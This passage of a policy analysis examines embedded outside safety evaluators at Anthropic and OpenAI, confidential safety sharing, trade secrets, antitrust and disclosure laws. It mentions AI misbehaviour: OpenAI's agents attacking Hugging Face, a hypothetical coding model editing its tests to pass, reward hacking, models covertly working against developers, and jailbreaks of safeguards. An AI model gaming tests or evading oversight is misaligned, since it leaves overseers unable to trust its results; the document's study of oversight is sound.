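- At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
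- At the top tier, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish. Only METR is at this level.

According to Reuters, Anthropic has only just begun working with evaluators other than METR, and they can see and publish less than METR can. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture as a step towards embedding evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, but it is not yet clear how much access Accenture has. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

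METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August risk report. According to METR, its 20 October review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and its 5 November review covered the risks of automating AI research.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The days at OpenAI in the summer suggest he is right about the volume, although METR's staff at Anthropic don't have to finish within a week. A bigger difference is that bank inspectors work for a regulator, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

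### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November divide the work by subject. The table compares their terms, using Transluce's announcement and the passages thezvi quotes from the others. A dash marks a term that neither those passages nor the press reports specify.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | — | — | — |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
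| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the inside of models |
| Material seen | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
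| Staff interviews | Pre-approved staff; others once OpenAI knows | — | Pre-approved researchers | — |
| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| OpenAI approves team members | — | — | Yes | — |

Apollo's agreement is the closest to what it asked for in July. Its team will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Checking the first claim requires training data and records of what engineers changed, and Apollo is to get some of both. Six people working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the team that investigated the Hugging Face incident on site. However,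 Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and had asked to study internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Within the selected training run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

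Transluce is to examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring to score well without doing the task properly. It can also run some of its own tests, and at least one of the models it can use is for internal use only. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The follow-on assessment planned for early 2027 would last about eight weeks and also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model. Examining those decisions would be especially useful because a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

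Unlike the other assessments, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it helps the public check OpenAI's claims less than the other assessments do.

### Is this employee-level access?

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in its announcement that its own access is not comparable to that. METR said in October that it would want access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have. By this measure, an evaluator needs to see only what a member of staff would use to answer the same question.

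OpenAI says in its general description of the programme, which ITPro quotes, that assessors may receive source code. Its descriptions of the work by Apollo, METR and Transluce, as thezvi quotes them, do not mention it. The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer did see internal code, so OpenAI has already found a way to share it with outsiders.

The restrictions on conversation are probably more serious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Her count fits OpenAI's descriptions, since only those of Apollo and Transluce mention researchers who can provide context. Von Arx argues that employees help outside researchers by telling them what they are missing.

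Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose an engineer at the invented company knows that her colleagues chose the quick repair for the coding model and did not log it properly. Under a similar rule, she could not tell the evaluators without her employer learning that she had approached them. The people on the approved list might be honest and still not know about the repair.

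An employee can also follow a lead into another part of the company, while each assessor is limited to an agreed subject. If METR finds a problem in one training run, it can't simply check whether the same problem occurred in the others. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this kind of compliance was one of the main reasons Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

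OpenAI replies that it is giving access where it matters most. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can seek a formal statement confirming something they learn informally. It notes that embedded evaluation has no standards yet.

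OpenAI's agreements do not meet Altman's promise, which was specific enough to test even though, as Anthropic also says, no agreed standard exists. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer. It was a month old when OpenAI announced its own, so at least one competitor considered broader access workable, though it is too early to know whether Anthropic was right. OpenAI could reasonably start with narrower access and expand it if nothing leaks, but it has not said what would lead it to expand it.

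### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI's promise was already in doubt before the company signed the agreements. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

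The researchers dispute the company's account. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking intellectual property.

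On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They worried that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

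OpenAI responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

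Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared. Even if the dismissals were justified, they are likely to make embedded evaluation harder. Staff who meet an assessor now know that two former colleagues say they lost their jobs over contact with outside safety groups. A cautious employee may decide to answer only the questions she is asked, and evaluators rely on people volunteering more. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors.

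The three researchers also criticised the November agreements. In a post quoted by NPR, Korbak argued that embedded auditing will fall short of its purpose if companies hire auditors for one narrow task instead of giving them the access an employee has. He said Altman had overpromised and OpenAI now wanted to back away from the promise quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

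These views come from people in a bitter dispute with their former employer. But Transluce confirms that it has less access than an employee, and OpenAI confirms in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed.

### Who the evaluators depend on

An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to go easy on the company. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions: frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should not have other significant business with them or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

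Accenture appears to fail the condition about commercial business. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025, and it helps other businesses deploy AI, so a damaging report on Claude, Anthropic's model, could hurt Accenture's sales.

Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's evaluation work directly. The letter does not rule this out, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. But a company that wants to be hired again can feel pressure to please its client even when its pay does not depend on what it finds. Anthropic says that it is paying because the work is urgent and that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example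 by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture seems unable to meet that condition while Anthropic funds its work.

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Refusing such an offer is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that a developer has tried to buy may still have a financial interest in staying on good terms with that developer.

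METR has stricter rules about money. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR says it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit on their models. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked together.

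Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the company's cooperation. METR is unusually frank about this. It says that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected its February and March exercise, influencing the option to leave silently and how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each of these decisions may have been sensible, but they all favoured the companies.

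Pooled or government funding would remove the pressure to please a paying client, but not the pressure METR describes, because Anthropic and OpenAI would still choose which evaluators to let in and whether to invite them back.

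## The case for confidential sharing between companies and with government

Evaluators who work inside a company usually hope to publish eventually. A developer can also send a safety finding directly to organizations that can act on it, such as a government agency or a rival whose models may have the same flaw, and tell the public later or not at all.

Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent show why confidential sharing can be sensible. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found them in 2025. In some circumstances, they could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Only OpenAI could have fixed them, so publishing them first would have helped attackers without speeding up the repair.

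Rival companies can also use a developer's findings. If the hypothetical developer whose coding model edited its tests told other companies on the day its engineers noticed, those companies, which probably use similar scoring programs, could search their own transcripts for the same trick that week. They would need to know what the cheating looks like, but not how the developer trains its models. A government agency that hears from several developers might notice that they all have the problem, which none of them could tell from its own records.

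Companies may also admit more in private. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI developers set up to work together on safety, makes this argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It expects companies to share less if they fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. Nuclear power and aviation so far provide better evidence on this than AI does.

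### A reporting pilot for the UK

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* describes a voluntary pilot to give officials earlier warning of new capabilities. Mulani and Whittlestone designed it after OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing how much computing power it had used. They first interviewed policy researchers, civil servants and staff at leading AI companies.

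Developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government policy unit. They would do this only for models that used an especially large amount of computing power or had especially general abilities. Each report would have two parts:

- Capabilities. The developer would describe the model's intended uses and its scores on them, list every evaluation for harmful tendencies or dangerous abilities with the results, and explain who ran the evaluations and under what safeguards.
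- Computing power. The developer would state how much computation the training needs and how long it takes, which chips it uses and how many, and where they are and who provides them.

The developer would file a fuller version before training, during training, before release and after release. Ideally, it would notify the government at least a month before training starts and again at least a month before release. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and send recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and security advisers.

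Mulani and Whittlestone also want officials to try the finished model, but they give three reasons why this can't replace the reports. The government may not have the expertise to repeat some of the company's tests, using a model doesn't reveal everything about it, and some of the information is valuable before training ends.

To protect secrets, only a few trusted team members could open unredacted reports. Government and companies would agree beforehand on how recipients may use each piece of information and with whom they may share it. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest specific assurances about how the information will be used, and possibly protection from liability, because companies might otherwise avoid tests that could reveal a risk. Open publication can discourage such tests too, but with confidential sharing the government can offer companies something in return.

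The public would learn little directly. Outside organisations could comment on the team's recommendations, but they would not see the reports behind them.

The plan would be cheap to try. However, three people would have had to follow several companies, relying mostly on the companies' own test results, whereas METR now has six people at Anthropic alone. The proposal also has no end date or criteria for success, so it is a pilot mainly in that it starts small.

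### Which information should go to whom

Belfield asks which individual facts about a training run should be public and which should go only to trusted actors, such as the company's home government. He lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before training begins.

| Information | How it would help | Belfield's view on who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Evaluators can reserve time, and schools and job centres can prepare | Weigh the public benefit against what rivals would learn about release plans |
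| Expected computing power | Shows whether the run will cross a regulatory threshold | Weigh the public benefit against what rivals would learn about costs |
| Description of training data | Biological sequence data, for example, may signal a biological risk | Weigh the public benefit against the commercial value of the data |
| Expected capabilities and risk level | Governments can prepare for new risks | Weigh the public benefit against what rivals would learn about performance |
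| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Reassures outsiders that the company will notice surprises | Share it, but leave out anything that exposes a security weakness |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Governments know who is training what, and where | Weigh the costs and benefits; give full details only to trusted actors if publishing them would increase risk |
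| Security measures | Governments can judge whether someone could steal or sabotage the model | Tell the public whether security is sufficient, and give governments the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Outsiders can later check whether the testing took place as planned | Little reason to keep it from the public |

Recipients could check some of these facts against each other. The length of the run, the computing power and the size of the dataset together give a rough idea of how capable the model will be. If a company predicted a modest model but planned an enormous run, recipients could ask it to explain the mismatch. Belfield adds that companies already hold all of this information, so reporting it should cost them little compared with training.

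His treatment of security is the most useful part because it separates a public conclusion from the details that would help an attacker. A company could do the same with other safety findings, though the public would have to trust the conclusion unless the government confirmed it.

For five of the eight items, Belfield concludes that someone must weigh the costs and benefits, but he doesn't say who. A company that decides alone will probably give its own costs more weight. The list is also mostly plans and forecasts. It covers how a company will watch for surprises during training, but the company would have to report any actual surprises through another channel, such as the updated reports in the UK proposal.

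### What government testers see

The first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, had a limited purpose. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, said the center would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements and work closely with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute.

The British institute's work with OpenAI shows how much a company will reveal to a recipient it trusts. From May 2025 the institute tested safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some protections so the testers could probe the others separately.

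The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden content. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, now took so many flagged attempts that OpenAI would probably ban the attacker before they succeeded.

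The public learned about this from a post by OpenAI, the company that was tested. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST both referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. OpenAI's post is fairly specific about the flaws, but outsiders cannot read the vulnerability reports or learn which problems remain.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, evaluators from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement does not include results from the evaluations.

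In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order also calls for a classified process for measuring what the models can do (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July, the White House shared a draft of the testing standards with the companies for comment, according to a news report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

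CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

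The center still publishes some guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which the center and two security agencies published on 16 October. The practices cover how developers can prepare for an incident, but they don't include test results for particular models.

### What rivals tell each other

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three kinds of information it covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously.

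The six participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as testing their own models or improving their defences. A company that learns about a rival's dangerous new capability is therefore not supposed to use that information to build a better product.

In its account of the first year, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum says that members exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this led to concrete improvements, but it does not describe any of them or say how many there were. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The commenter still thinks a company's lawyers and communications staff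 might approve sharing safety research with rivals that they would not let it publish, because there is less risk of bad press.

In 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still exploring what to share with governments. The companies also use the channel for a more commercial purpose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that they exchange information about Chinese competitors who train cheap imitations on the output of American models. The companies have warned that these imitations may lack safeguards, but the companies also lose customers to them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the information shared through the Forum is about safety.

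The public learned much more when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in summer 2025, because both companies published their findings. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in the tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Readers could compare each company's account of its models with a competitor's. But the models were already public, so the companies could not use the exercise to warn anyone before release. Participation was also voluntary, and either company could decline to do it again.

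OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The companies have not said whether they will publish anything from these talks.

### Can the public trust what it cannot check?

Critics of confidential sharing object that the public has to take the word of a company and an agency that the problem is under control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

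One reply is that secrecy can be temporary, as it was for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Recipients could also publish figures that reveal no secrets, such as how many flaws they reported, how many the company fixed and how long the fixes took. The Forum could publish these figures for its members without naming them.

These replies work less well for a hazardous finding that has to stay secret permanently. The agency could then publish its conclusion without the evidence, so that people wouldn't have to depend on the company's version. At present the American center isn't publishing conclusions either. Confidential sharing can make models safer in the meantime, but people outside the channel have little reason to be confident that it has.

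### Competition law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that share safety information may worry about breaking it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, argues that AI companies cooperate in the same areas in which they compete, and that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model clears it.

The legal risk depends mainly on what the companies discuss. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that policy as a useful model for sharing jailbreaks, incident reports and defensive techniques. It does not settle whether rivals may discuss release dates or the pace of development, which are much closer to what they compete on.

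Belfield sees no competition problem when a company gives information to the public or to a government. If the company wants to inform rivals, it can share only what is necessary, or go through a government or another third party. The Forum already acts as such a third party.

American officials seem open to narrow cooperation but wary of anything broader. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, however, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In November 2026 a business lobby asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

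Asianet Newsable reports that two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. OpenAI says its current talks do not need one.

Even with officials' support, companies would face some legal risk, because agency guidance does not stop private parties from suing. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow down progress. A pilot looks fairly safe under American law if companies discuss only flaws, threats and incidents, but not if they also discuss when to release their models.

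### Agencies that depend on the companies

CAISSI gets access to companies' models through voluntary agreements, so a company could decline to send its next model if the center published a damaging result. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry.

There is no public evidence that the companies asked the center to stop publishing. OpenAI has called for the center to get more money and support, and the informal reporting line to the White House suggests that the pressure could also come from inside the government.

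An agency can also be frank in private with a company it depends on. The American and British testers both told OpenAI about serious flaws, and OpenAI fixed many of them. But OpenAI wanted to fix those flaws, so neither case shows what would happen if an agency concluded that a company should not release a profitable model.

A government can also use its other powers, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. Such actions give companies a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but may also make them hesitate to volunteer bad news.

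Making some reports compulsory would be a better answer. According to Lau and colleagues, a draft bill in Congress would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. An agency would then get the most serious facts even if the company did not want to share them.

Mulani and Whittlestone warn that compulsory sharing may reduce the amount and usefulness of what companies report. The Frontier Model Forum would keep both mandatory reporting for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings. It does not want voluntarily shared information to trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

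Someone still has to decide which events are serious. The American guidance of 16 October describes a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The hypothetical coding model edited its tests during training, and its engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that was significant. If they decided it was not, the agency might never learn about the edits.

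## The companies' case for limits on disclosure

A developer can usually keep its trade secrets if it reports an incident to a regulator in confidence, but it may lose them permanently if it publishes the same report. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they feared this loss, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies also have other reasons for caution, some of which have little to do with profit.

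### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors do not know it and could not easily discover it by legitimate means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An early draft of an AI safety bill in the New York State Legislature likewise required efforts "reasonable under the circumstances". Protection requires no registration and has no expiry date, but it ends once the information becomes generally known.

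A company can share a trade secret without losing its legal right to it, as long as the people it tells have a duty to keep it confidential. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to safety data in 1984, in a case about test results that the chemical company Monsanto had given the government to get its pesticides approved. The court held that such data could be the company's property, but that an owner loses that right by disclosing the secret to people with no obligation to protect it.

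Even if a developer trusts METR to be discreet, it needs a confidentiality agreement before letting METR read its training code. Without one, a rival that later obtained the code could argue that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to protect it.

Trade secret law protects less information than companies might like. A rival may lawfully discover the same method independently or work it out from a public model. A bad test result is unlikely to be a trade secret merely because it would embarrass the company. But contracts can cover much more. Reuters saw one whose wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

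### How safety evidence reveals a company's methods

Safety evidence is often in the same file as a company's secrets, which makes it hard to publish one without revealing the other. For example, the invented developer kept a record when its coding model learned to edit tests. To judge whether the repair worked, an evaluator needs to know how the scoring program rewarded the cheating. Details of that program would also show a competitor what the developer rewards and how it grades long tasks. The record may also list failed repairs, which the competitor would then know not to try.

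Training transcripts show the tasks a model practised on, which may include material that belongs to someone else. Andrea Martinez, in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that developers often license other firms' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements. Publishing that information could breach those agreements.

Even a single number can be valuable to a competitor. If a company reports that its new model matches a rival's but took a quarter of the computing power to train, the rival learns that a fourfold saving is possible, which may be enough to make it look for one. Charnock and colleagues add that competitors could learn about a new training run long before the release from details about computing power and model families. They also raise the safety concern that competitors may feel they have to automate their own research faster if a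 company reveals that it has shifted much of its computing power to internal use.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. A company could tell auditors at once which models are related and tell the public after a short delay, and it could publish summary measures of computing power in place of exact figures. They also pick out four disclosures that they think would be useful at little cost to the company:

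- which worrying behaviours it monitors in its internal models, and how it plans to respond to them;
- broadly, how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- which safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how.

Companies sometimes publish competitive information voluntarily. After signing the November agreements, OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which thezvi welcomes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the data probably give rivals some idea of how quickly OpenAI's training is improving.

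### Security, privacy and legal risk

The security argument applies to some safety information much more than to the rest. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or the model. A company can usually publish the principles it trains a model to follow without exposing a weakness, but publishing the signals its monitor looks for would usually expose one. Hazardous information has to stay private even if it has no commercial value.

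Internal records also contain information about people. A training log may name the engineer who chose a repair that later failed, and publishing it could expose her to harassment. Her colleagues might then write less candid logs, which would be bad for safety. An earlier version of New York's law, reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, let companies redact material to protect the privacy of employees or customers. The current version does not list privacy as a reason, although companies may still redact whatever other laws require them to.

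A frank incident report can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents, and a company facing such a suit will hesitate to publish a candid account of another. Companies can lose legal privilege, which keeps their communications with their lawyers out of court, by showing those communications to outsiders. This is presumably why Anthropic does not give METR access to privileged material.

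Selling shares to the public makes company lawyers even more careful. Reuters reports that the developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings. A company that lists in the United States must describe its material risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading or leaves out something important. Securities rules also restrict what the company may say to promote its shares before the offering. Its lawyers will therefore want every public statement about safety to agree with the prospectus, which is hard to arrange when an independent evaluator writes the statement and chooses when to release it. Evaluators inside the company may also learn information that would move the share price, which they would not be allowed to trade on or pass on.

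Directors also have duties to shareholders. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists these duties, trade secrets and private lawsuits among the legal risks of agreements to slow AI development. A shareholder might similarly complain if directors gave away valuable methods that no law required them to publish, though US courts usually defer to directors' business judgment. But securities law can favour disclosure, since a serious safety problem may be a risk that belongs in a prospectus.

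Finally, disclosure takes staff time. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a comment in the German parliament's lobby register on a draft of the European Union's code of practice, objects to six-monthly reports on whether a company is following its safety framework, arguing that they would divert safety engineers and researchers to "producing redundant documentation". This is a fair complaint about routine paperwork, but a weak reason to withhold a test result that the company has already written up.

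### Keeping evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals

Evaluators who leave a company still remember what they learned there. According to Reuters, the developers worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and in October 2026 they were discussing two measures to prevent this. Company employees would observe embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

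Observers could stop someone from copying files or looking at unrelated projects. They would also see which transcripts an evaluator opened and whom she talked to, so the company might learn what she suspected before she finished checking it. Employees might say less with a colleague listening, particularly at OpenAI after the October dismissals. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, who wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to third parties. Automatic logs of which files an evaluator opens would protect secrets while inhibiting conversations less, though the company could still see what interested her.

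A ban on working at two developers at once is easier to justify, but there are few qualified evaluators. METR has six people inside Anthropic and an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so any ban the companies have adopted presumably applies to individuals, not whole organisations. METR would then have to stop its two teams from sharing secrets, which would make it harder to notice that both companies' monitors have the same weakness.

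Neither measure would stop an evaluator from finishing at OpenAI on Friday and starting at Anthropic on Monday. A waiting period between assignments would, though Reuters does not report that the companies proposed one. After a four-month assignment like Apollo's, a three-month wait would keep each evaluator away from other developers for three months in every seven. She could spend that time working on public models or writing up her findings. California law voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so the waiting period would probably have to bind her employer, which could agree not to send her to another developer during the wait. She could still resign and join a rival developer, but she would still have to keep the first developer's secrets.

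A short waiting period seems reasonable for people who have seen training code or reward design. It makes less sense for people who have read only test results, which go out of date quickly and reveal much less about how the company trains its models.

### What the law requires companies to publish

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of its wording. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

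The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page explains that the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties underlying the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

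| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| What large developers publish | Their risk framework; with each new model, summaries of risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | Summaries of their framework and model reports, if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
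| What they may withhold | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | Details that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Whether they must explain removals | Yes, as far as the reason for the removal allows | The same | No such duty in the publication rule |
| What they must keep | The unredacted information, for five years | The same | Records of architecture, evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market |
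| What they report to officials | Risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; detailed records on request |

The American laws make it easier for the public to spot what is missing. They require a company to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, whereas the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets companies remove "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets, without an explanation. However, the EU code gives officials access to more information. A company that signs it has to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture ready for the EU's AI Office, while Anthropic does not show its architecture even to METR.

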